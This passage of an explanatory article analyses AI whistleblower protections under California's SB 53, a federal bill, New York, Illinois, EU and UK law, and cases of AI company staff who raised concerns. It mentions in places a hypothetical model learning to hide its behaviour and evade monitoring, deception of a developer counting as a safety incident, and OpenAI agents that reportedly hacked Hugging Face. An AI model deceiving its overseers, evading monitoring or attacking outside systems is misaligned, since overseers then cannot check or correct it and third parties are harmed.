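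Section 1107.1 also limits who can receive a protected internal report. Outside the employee's own chain of command, the recipient must be "another covered employee" with power to act, and a compliance officer who runs the reporting channel might not clearly qualify. A court would probably find that handling such reports makes the officer responsible for addressing the risk, and therefore a covered employee, because otherwise the law would require companies to build a channel that left its users unprotected.

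### If the company retaliates

SB 53 divides the burden of proof as Ganz and Koch recommend. Once an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their punishment, the company must prove that it had legitimate, independent reasons for the punishment. LawAI notes that the same rule applies to staff who sue under section 1102.5.

The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided, for example to stop a dismissal. The judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether refusing would make other staff afraid to speak up. The order stays in force while the company appeals, but the company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. A quick order could matter more than compensation two years later to someone whose visa depends on the job.

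SB 53 is less clear about what money employees can recover. It lets a court award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, but does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages. Luskin expects long litigation over this. The law firm Greenberg Traurig is more confident, and tells employers in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* that covered employees may seek damages for any harm they suffer. The Act adds its remedies to those under other state laws, which supports the firm's view but doesn't settle the question.

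The Public Press noted that SB 53 does not mention clawbacks of vested equity, which OpenAI once threatened. The omission means little, because the Act does not list any forms of retaliation. If a company cancelled someone's shares because they wrote to the Attorney General, most judges would consider it retaliation. It is less clear whether a former employee still counts as a covered employee, which matters because OpenAI's threats were directed at people who were leaving.

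California's usual penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, paid to the employee. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) calls this insufficient because frontier AI staff often earn several hundred thousand dollars a year. An Anthropic engineer on the median pay that Ganz and Koch cite earns more than $10,000 a week. One defence of the penalty is that AI companies face the same one as every other employer in the state.

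Even the $10,000 penalty may not apply to retaliation for reporting a danger that breaks no law, because section 1102.5 imposes it for violations "of this section" and SB 53 put the protection for such reports in section 1107.1. The $1 million penalty in SB 53 covers failures to publish or report, false statements and breaches of the framework, but not retaliation. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* lists the retaliation laws that the Labor Commissioner enforces. It includes sections 1102.5 and 1137 but not 1107.1, though it may be out of date. An employee has one year to complain to the Commissioner under section 1102.5.

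Luskin also criticises SB 53 for allowing arbitration agreements, which send disputes to a private hearing instead of a court. California may not have been able to prohibit them. The state already has a law against making workers give up their right to sue, but a court order stops the Labor Commissioner from enforcing it against arbitration agreements covered by federal law. If AI companies use these agreements widely, judges will have few chances to publicly answer the questions SB 53 leaves open.

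### What the state must do with a report

SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate a whistleblower's report or to respond by a deadline. The hotline law requires the Attorney General to refer calls to the appropriate authority for review, but there may be no such authority for a danger that breaks no law. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

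AIWI made a related criticism of the expert panel that advised Newsom, arguing that insiders who hear nothing back may feel powerless and go to the public. It pointed to European rules that set response deadlines of seven days and three months. SB 53 requires monthly updates for people who report internally, but none for people who report to the state.

A duty to act on reports of lawful dangers would have meant little without a body that had the power to act, such as the oversight board proposed in SB 1047. The Attorney General may pass reports to the Governor, the Legislature, federal officials or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A warning could therefore lead to a new law or to pressure on a company, but the employee has no assurance that it will. The law could easily have promised a reply within a fixed time, and I can find no good reason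 for leaving that out.

From 2027, the Attorney General must also produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It will not show how many people reported internally, told a federal authority or used section 1102.5. Because there are so few frontier developers, it may also have to be vague to avoid identifying anyone. A low number in the first report could mean that there was little to report, that staff were afraid to come forward, or that the companies fixed problems themselves.

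### The training run

The researcher in the first section warned a manager, and then the Attorney General, that a model in training was learning to hide its behaviour, but Section 1102.5 protected neither warning.

SB 53 protects both if the researcher's job includes assessing this kind of risk and the researcher has reasonable cause to believe the danger is catastrophic. The company could dispute whether early test results justify fearing more than 50 casualties.

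The researcher might also be able to argue that the company broke the law by failing to report a critical safety incident, since a model's deceiving its developer to avoid monitoring can be one. Any employee could then report that failure. But deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count, and the duty to report applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A court would have to decide whether that includes a model still in training that has not yet reached that figure.

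### A false public statement

A safety researcher reads that the company's new model gives no useful help with biological weapons, but knows from running the tests that it does.

This is the clearest case for protection. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so both sections protect the researcher who reports the statement to a manager, the Attorney General or a federal authority. Section 1102.5 also protects a report to the Office of Emergency Services. Neither section protects posting a correction online or giving an interview to a reporter.

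The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable, perhaps because a later test gave a different result. This defence could protect the company from a penalty, but it would not make it lawful to fire the researcher, who needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. If the researcher knew about the later test and ignored it, a court might find the belief unreasonable.

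### A rumour in the sales team

Suppose a sales employee hears from an engineer that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Because the sales employee has no safety duties, SB 53 almost certainly does not cover them. If their only concern is that the capability is dangerous, the law does not protect a report to the Attorney General, or even to their manager.

But if the company's published framework promises not to release such a model without certain safeguards, and the company is selling it without them, that would be a violation, which any employee may report. It would therefore help the sales employee to read the framework before writing to anyone. A court would have to judge whether a colleague's remark gave the employee reasonable cause, and trying to check the remark first would help.

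The sales employee could also pass the rumour to a safety researcher. If the researcher has reasonable cause to believe it, section 1107.1 would protect the researcher's report, because the section does not require first-hand knowledge. It would not protect the sales employee for telling the researcher.

If the company fired the sales employee anyway, the employee could sue for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy. Luskin thinks this older doctrine already gives AI employees in California significant rights, though LawAI considers it unpredictable.

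### A contracted tester

A company hires a specialist tester for three months to attack a model and look for dangerous behaviour. The tester finds some and, after the company ignores it, wants to tell the state.

The Legislature removed contractors from the bill, and the Assembly privacy committee understood this to leave outside testers and auditors unprotected. A genuinely independent contractor has no claim under SB 53 if the company ends the contract, and the ban on restrictive contracts protects only covered employees. Outside testers can still report an incident through the state's public portal, but SB 53 does not protect them if they do.

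Some people whom companies call contractors may still have rights. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee. Section 1102.5 also counts certain "client employers" as employers, broadly meaning businesses that use workers supplied by a labour contractor. A tester supplied by a staffing agency might therefore be protected when reporting a violation, and Greenberg Traurig advises developers to check their suppliers' practices for this reason. Protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law is much less certain, because a court would know that the Legislature had deliberately removed contractors from the bill.

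The exclusion of contractors is the hardest to defend, because contractors often do the kind of testing that finds dangers. Besides the business groups' concern about who counts as an employee, companies may worry about giving temporary staff a legal right to disclose secrets, but contractors would disclose them to the same officials as employees do.

### A risk expected to kill 40 people

If a covered employee estimates that a flaw in a model could lead to an accident with 40 deaths, the risk appears to fall below the threshold, which requires that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury.

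Serious injuries count as well as deaths, so an accident that killed 40 people and badly injured 11 would exceed the threshold of 50. An accident with an expected toll of 40 deaths may also qualify, because the actual toll could be much higher. Suppose the employee thinks that the accident, if it happens, has an 80% chance of killing 20 people and a 20% chance of killing 120. The average is 40, but a court could well call the one-in-five chance of 120 deaths a foreseeable and material risk. If the accident could not harm more than 40 people, and would do less than $1 billion in damage, the employee would need to find a violation of law.

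LawAI calls the casualty threshold unprecedented in whistleblower law. The Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect reports of safety hazards without such a threshold. A defender of the threshold could argue that SB 53 creates a special right to report lawful conduct in one industry, and that limiting this right to disasters keeps ordinary disagreements about product safety out of court. Using the same definition for the companies' duties and the employees' reports also keeps the law simple.

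A high threshold makes more sense for the companies' duties, which cost money to meet, than for employees' reports. A report to the Attorney General does a company little harm unless the warning is well founded, and few people would want an employee who foresees 40 deaths to stay silent because that number is below the threshold.

### A conversation with an outside evaluator

An independent organisation is testing a company's model, and a covered employee believes the company has hidden alarming results from the testers. The employee sends the testers the results, and the company fires the employee.

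SB 53 does not protect an employee's disclosure to an outside evaluator, because the evaluator is neither a public authority nor a colleague. This is true even if the employee is right about the danger and the company has broken the law. The law would protect a report to the Attorney General that the company was hiding results, if the employee reasonably believed that the company had made a false statement about its testing or that the danger was catastrophic.

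The case is harder if talking to evaluators is part of the employee's job. The company may have authorised some disclosures and not others, perhaps without writing down which. The employee could argue that they were only doing their job, but section 1107.1 does not protect them if the company disagrees.

Suppose the employee told both the evaluator and the Attorney General. The employee would have to show that the report to the Attorney General contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee just for contacting the evaluator. It might struggle to prove that if it had not punished other staff for sharing similar results.

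## What do federal, other state and European rules add?

SB 53 protects staff who report a danger that breaks no law, but only if they have safety duties at a handful of companies. A federal bill would extend that protection to almost anyone paid to work on AI, but Congress has not passed it. General whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois already cover reports of dangers that break no law. Since August 2026, the European Union has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act.

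### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. Its other sponsors were Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the matching House bill, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

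The bill covers reports on two subjects. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

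The danger doesn't have to break a law or threaten a minimum number of people, so an employee who expects an accident to kill 40 people could report it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal law has protected reports of "substantial and specific" dangers for decades, and that courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe.

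However, the first employee to notice a danger can't yet accuse the company of failing to respond to it, so the bill, read literally, might not protect that employee's first warning to a manager. It might protect only a complaint made after the manager had done nothing. The researcher worried about a training run would have a good claim if punished for the letter to the Attorney General, but a weaker one if punished for the earlier conversation. A court would probably try to avoid this result, because the bill expressly protects internal reports. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

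The bill has no threshold for computing power or revenue. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays a person for work, and it covers the use of AI as well as its development, so a hospital employee could report a dangerous diagnostic system. It excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors.

The bill would give former employees and current and former independent contractors the same protection as staff. That would help contracted testers, whom SB 53 leaves out. Unpaid testers would still have no protection, and Sayidali and colleagues note that a company can also cut off a tester's access to its models. The bill would stop an outside evaluator from punishing an employee who reported a developer, but it doesn't clearly stop the developer from dropping the evaluator.

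The bill protects employees who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports inside the company to a supervisor or to someone the employee reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem. It does not protect disclosures to the press.

Luskin describes the required standard as good faith, but the bill protects information about conduct that the person "reasonably believes" is a violation or vulnerability. A sincere employee who ignored obvious contrary evidence could therefore lose their case. The report must also be a "lawful act". An employee who hands over trade secrets to report a danger that breaks no law could fail that requirement, because the bill does not extend the existing federal immunity to such dangers.

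Luskin would also like the bill to cover a company's failure to follow its own safety procedures. A large developer that breaks its published framework violates SB 53, but the first half of the federal definition covers only federal law. An engineer who reported a skipped test would have to argue that skipping it left a substantial and specific danger unaddressed.

### Enforcement and pay

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under the procedure Congress created for airline whistleblowers. The burden of proof would be the same as under SB 53. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

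The bill gives employees years to bring a court case, but they normally have only 90 days to file the initial complaint under the airline procedure. An employee who spends four months looking for a lawyer might lose the right to sue without ever knowing they had it.

An employee who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. For an Anthropic engineer on the median pay that Ganz and Koch cite, twice a year's pay would be about $1.1 million if the court counted equity, and roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if it counted only cash. Courts usually subtract what the person has earned elsewhere, so an engineer who joined a competitor within weeks would receive much less.

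Employees could not waive these rights by contract, and employers could not force them into arbitration before they sought relief. SB 53 has no comparable ban on arbitration.

Sayidali and colleagues think these protections come too late for people who are still deciding whether to speak. The bill stops a company from enforcing a silencing agreement against a whistleblower, but doesn't penalise the company for writing one. In finance, the SEC can punish a company for the agreement alone. It brought a record number of such cases in the 2024 fiscal year, including one with an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI could have applied to OpenAI's exit papers.

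They also want the bill to list the cancellation of equity as a form of retaliation. A court could well find that the existing ban already covers it, because the ban includes discrimination "in any other manner" and extends to terms that apply after employment ends. Listing it would settle that question, but the employee might still struggle to prove what shares in a private company were worth.

The bill offers no financial reward for a tip. Luskin explains that Congress usually creates rewards only when it sets broad standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI.

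The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concluded that the bill met almost all of the institute's recommendations, most importantly by protecting reports of dangers. Twenty-two organisations later urged the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both versions as "Introduced" on 4 May.

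In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already covered them. *The Future of AI Regulation*, Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, describes the Senate and House bills as still pending. If neither passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

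### The wider AI bills, and the threat to state law

Obernolte has supported federal whistleblower protection while trying to limit state regulation of AI. LawAI notes that he led the effort behind a 2025 budget provision to restrict such regulation, which the Senate later removed. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act that combined the two aims. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) includes whistleblower protections in its summary of the draft. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

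Such a measure could override SB 53's special protections, because they apply only to AI developers. California's general whistleblower law would be harder to override because it covers every industry, but it would protect fewer reports if SB 53's duties disappeared and no federal duties replaced them. Employees' protection would then depend on how well Congress had drafted the substitute.

Two later proposals also favoured a single national standard. Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would also override state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)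 and other groups urged senators not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. In their letter, they called whistleblower protection important but did not include it among their minimum demands.

By December 2026 the leading federal bills had moved away from overriding state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and found that none would displace stronger state laws. All three bills, none of which has become law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

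Whistleblowers are not prominent in any of the three bills. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, lists the safety frameworks, incident reports, government oversight and civil penalties promised by the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, but does not mention protection for staff. Hashim and colleagues did not mention it for any of the bills either. Long bills often contain clauses that summaries omit, so this is weak evidence that the protections are missing.

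The bills could help whistleblowers even without such clauses. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards. If a company in California released a model that fell short, an employee in any job could report the violation of federal law under the state's general whistleblower statute. The bill would also place government evaluators inside the companies, where staff could speak to them in person. The FRONTIER Act would help whistleblowers less because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

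### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it contains no whistleblower protections. An early version would have barred developers from punishing staff who told the company or the state Attorney General about a risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had broken a law. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill in June 2025.

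Employees lost less from the removal than they would have from a similar change in California. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects a worker who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers every industry, sets no casualty threshold, and includes former employees and many independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as an exception to the usual state rule, which protects only reports of legal violations.

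New York's Section 740 requires workers to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. They may skip this step in some circumstances, such as when the danger is imminent and serious or they reasonably expect a supervisor to destroy evidence. Having to tell the employer first could expose someone who would rather contact the authorities anonymously. California lets employees go straight to the state. New York's remedies are more generous, with reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for wilful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

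Illinois enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027, and it will require annual independent audits from 2028. The state's general Whistleblower Act protects employees who report legal violations or substantial and specific dangers, whether or not frontier AI employees can use any whistleblower terms in SB 315 itself. The Act requires a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than a reasonable one. SB 315 will add legal duties that employees can cite in their reports, for instance if a company obstructs an audit.

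### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the first duties for developers of general-purpose models. During that year, a person who reported a breach of those duties could rely on the Directive only if the report also involved a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

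The Directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and people who work for contractors or suppliers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. Whistleblowers must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. They may report internally or go straight to an authority, and may go public under the conditions described in the first section.

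European law may protect the researcher who reports the seemingly lawful training run, even though it covers only reports of breaches, not of dangers in general. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from development. A developer that ignored signs that its model was learning to evade monitoring might well be breaching that duty. The Directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the conduct is technically legal.

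An employee who meets the Directive's conditions is not liable for disclosing trade secrets. If the employer then harms the employee, the court presumes the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Each member state sets its own compensation and penalties, so the value of a claim depends on the country.

The European Commission opened a reporting tool for the AI Act on 24 November 2025. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. People with a professional connection to a developer can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They can stay anonymous and still answer questions and follow the case through an encrypted inbox. This comes close to one of the channels the "right to warn" signatories wanted, although a regulator runs it, not the companies.

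In its guide to whistleblower law, AIWI says that having an agency with the power to act is as important as the protection itself. The AI Office has had that power over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Attorney General has no comparable authority over a danger that breaks no law.

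In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until as late as December 2027 or August 2028. The delay would reduce what staff could report, because a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply. It would not change the date for whistleblower protection or delay the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier employees.

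### What a researcher could rely on today

California's general statute protects a researcher in San Francisco who reports a suspected violation of law. If the researcher has safety duties at a frontier developer, SB 53 protects a report of a catastrophic danger. Bloomberg Government notes that at a publicly traded company, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect a report about securities fraud, for example if managers misled investors about a model's safety. The researcher could also write to the EU's AI Office, but California's general statute would not protect a report that concerned only European law.

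The rules are simpler for researchers in New York. Section 740 protects them when they report a substantial and specific danger, whatever their job, and it also protects many contractors. Researchers should normally tell their employer first. From January 2027, the section will also cover reports of RAISE Act breaches.

London is outside the EU, so a researcher there depends on Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996. It protects a worker who discloses information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that somebody's health or safety is likely to be endangered. This applies even if only one person is in danger and no law has been broken. Reports of legal breaches also qualify, even if the law is foreign, so the worker could tell their employer about a breach of the EU's AI Act or of SB 53.

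The London researcher would struggle to find an authority to tell. British law makes it easiest to report to the employer or to a body on an official list, but Britain has no general AI regulator to list. The Health and Safety Executive, which mainly enforces workplace safety law, may be the closest fit. Reports elsewhere, including to the AI Office or the press, must meet stricter conditions. Compensation for a worker who wins has no cap, and no contract can prevent a protected disclosure.

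| Regime | Who | What | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers' employees with duties for serious incidents | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of SB 53 | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Court orders and attorney's fees; other damages uncertain |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI; failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, some colleagues | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |
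| New York, section 740 (in force) | Current and former employees; many contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies, usually after an attempt to tell the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act (in force) | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Government agencies and people in charge at the company | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, a civil penalty |
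| EU Directive and AI Act (in force for AI Act breaches since August 2026) | Almost anyone with a work connection, including contractors and volunteers | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | The company, national authorities, the AI Office; the public under conditions | Set by each member state; the employer must disprove retaliation |
| United Kingdom, Employment Rights Act (in force) | Employees and many other workers | Danger to anyone's health or safety; breaches of law | The employer and listed bodies; others under stricter conditions | Unlimited compensation; in dismissal cases, possible pay until the hearing |

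## What has happened to AI employees who raised concerns?

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI and xAI dismissed five people who had raised safety concerns or worked closely with outside safety researchers, and a sixth left Anthropic to warn the public. The laws described so far protect employees who report certain dangers to certain people, and they clearly cover little of what these six did. Most of what is known comes from the employees, because companies seldom explain a dismissal in detail, and much of it is still allegation.

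### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and The Information reported that the company suspected him of leaking. He gave his account that June in an interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz pointed out at the time that the details of the dismissal are Aschenbrenner's version.

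Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent it to members of the board. In extracts in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said that the board then "hassled leadership about security", that executives were very unhappy with him, and that human resources gave him an official warning.

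OpenAI dismissed him several months later, after he shared a different document with some outside researchers. The document set out ideas on preparedness, safety and security, and he called sharing it "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". But he said the company told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of the earlier memo.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure. Both sides could be describing the same decision. The shared document may have prompted OpenAI's investigation, and the memo may then have led the company to dismiss him rather than warn him.

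If Aschenbrenner could have proved in a Californian court that someone at OpenAI had told him the memo was the deciding factor in his dismissal, the company would have struggled to show that it would have dismissed him anyway.

First, though, the memo would have had to count as a protected report. The directors were probably suitable recipients under section 1102.5, because they had authority over everyone at the company. But the memo was about weak security, and in early 2024 no law clearly required an AI company to guard its models well, so it probably disclosed no violation. Aschenbrenner is not known to have sued.

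The same memo would have a better chance of legal protection today. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to follow them. An employee who told the board that the company wasn't following its framework would be reporting a violation of law, whatever their job.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim's allegations are far more detailed because he is suing. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed the complaint, *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), in a California state court on 9 June.

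Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok, in April 2024, when it had about thirty staff. xAI promoted him that December, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, one of its founders. He alleges that over the next nine months he repeatedly warned Ba, the company's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks and the leader of a research team that Grok might give people usable help with making bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 he proposed tougher tests for biological risks and more training to make Grok refuse dangerous questions.

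Kim also came to believe that Grok treated racial groups differently. That July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. Kim then moved to the safety team full-time. In August he sent a written report on discrimination to xAI's legal department, and he later presented the findings to Musk. Kim alleges that Ba dismissed warnings from him and others, saying "AI safety is useless".

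On Friday 12 September 2025, Kim briefed Musk on the project and planned to demonstrate the results to xAI's leaders the following week. On Monday evening, Ba told Kim the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, who said there was no basis for the decision. According to Kim, Hendrycks argued with Ba again that night and said that Ba kept changing his reason.

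That remark about the project is the closest the complaint comes to giving the company's side, and Kim is the one reporting it. Civil cases filed in June rarely reach trial by December, so all of this is one side's allegation. If Kim's contract requires arbitration, xAI could ask the court to move the case to a private hearing, and the public might never learn the result.

### Why Kim relies on older law

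Governor Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks after Kim's dismissal, and its whistleblower protections took effect on 1 January 2026. California courts presume that a new statute applies only to conduct after it takes effect, unless the Legislature clearly provides otherwise. Kim therefore had to rely on laws that already existed in September 2025.

Kim's main claim is under section 1102.5. A second, under section 98.6 of the Labor Code, concerns the same conduct but may be easier to prove. Since 2024, courts have presumed retaliation under that section when an employer acts within 90 days of a protected report. Kim's August report and September briefing fall within that period. He also claims wrongful dismissal against public policy, unfair competition, and breach of an implied promise of fair dealing, because he believes xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. SpaceX is a defendant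 because it bought xAI in February 2026 and took on its liabilities.

Under older law, Kim has to present his warnings about danger as reports of lawbreaking. For the weapons warnings, his lawyers cite a federal law against distributing information about explosives or weapons of mass destruction. It applies only if the distributor knows that the recipient intends to use the information for violence, and a company seldom knows this about a chatbot's users. For the bias findings, they cite a California policy that nobody "should" suffer discrimination in the design or use of AI. It is unclear whether a private company can violate such a statement.

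Consumer law may help Kim more. He says he believed xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe, unbiased and accurate. If a company's own tests contradict what it tells buyers, a court can treat that as ordinary deception without having to settle a new legal question about AI.

Kim only needs to have had reasonable cause to believe that xAI was breaking one of these laws. But the court will want to know what he believed when he spoke, and several of his complaints, about too few staff or too little testing, sound like warnings of danger rather than lawbreaking. His decision to send the bias report to the legal department is better evidence that he saw a legal problem.

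The timing also helps Kim, since xAI dismissed him three days after he briefed Musk. If Ba did keep changing his explanation, Hendrycks could testify about that, and a jury could infer that none of Ba's reasons was the real one. But Kim had been complaining since December 2024, and xAI had kept him on and let him work on safety full-time. xAI could argue that it dismissed him because something other than his complaints had changed.

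SB 53 would have solved only part of Kim's problem if it had been in force. By July 2025 he was collecting data on catastrophic risks, so he was probably the kind of employee the law covers, and a warning that Grok could help someone build a biological weapon closely matches its definition of such a risk. However, his last reports before his dismissal were about racial bias, which is not a catastrophic risk under the law. xAI could have accepted that the law protected his weapons warnings but denied that they influenced the dismissal.

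### Jacob Coxon's public warning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, before speaking publicly about his concerns. On 8 September 2026, he wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is out (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). He also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead without acting responsibly (Reuters, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026). He left partly because OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

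Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, a scientist there, called him "correct". Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years. Coxon had told a very large audience what many insiders already thought, and had accused the companies of carrying on regardless. He had not revealed any secret test results.

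California's whistleblower laws would not have covered Coxon's post even if he had still worked at Anthropic. They protect people who report specific information to somebody with the power to deal with it, and Coxon was giving the public his judgement of a whole industry. The same words might not have qualified in a letter to the Attorney General either, since SB 53 requires a "specific and substantial" danger.

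After Coxon resigned, the main legal risk he faced was a lawsuit over his contract. Anthropic had said in 2024 that it was removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements and would not enforce the old ones. A general warning about extinction also reveals no confidential information. Anthropic's contract terms and his omission of confidential details therefore probably did more to protect his freedom to speak than any whistleblower law.

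Solender writes that Coxon gave up his equity when he left. Coxon may have sacrificed less than Kokotajlo, who risked units he had earned over two years at OpenAI. At technology companies, equity commonly does not vest during the first year, so an employee who leaves after four months often has none to keep.

Hubinger and Marks arguably took the greater risk, because they still had jobs to lose. California forbids employers to control their staff's political activities, and a court might apply that rule to someone who calls for new laws. It is less clear whether the rule covers a statement that AI could kill everyone. Both men posted under their own names, so they presumably did not expect Anthropic to punish them. In 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter did so anonymously.

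Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days, and Reuters judged the reaction broader than the one to earlier warnings from AI company staff. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said he was working on a bill with colleagues from both parties and pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks.

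Little of this could become law quickly. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, had planned a vote on data centres but nothing broader on AI. None of the proposals Solender describes was about protecting staff who speak up.

Some lawmakers were also unconvinced. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. Officials can check a test result or a meeting record, but they can do very little with a statement of belief. Still, his public statement had dozens of legislators discussing AI by the end of the week, which a confidential letter to the Attorney General would not have done.

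### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Four days after Coxon's post, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators much more access to the company. Less than three weeks later, the company dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on an investigation involving outside evaluators.

OpenAI had allowed the research groups METR and Redwood Research to spend six days examining how its AI agents came to hack Hugging Face. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI for the investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on it. Balesni was also trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models "monitorable", meaning that people can check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

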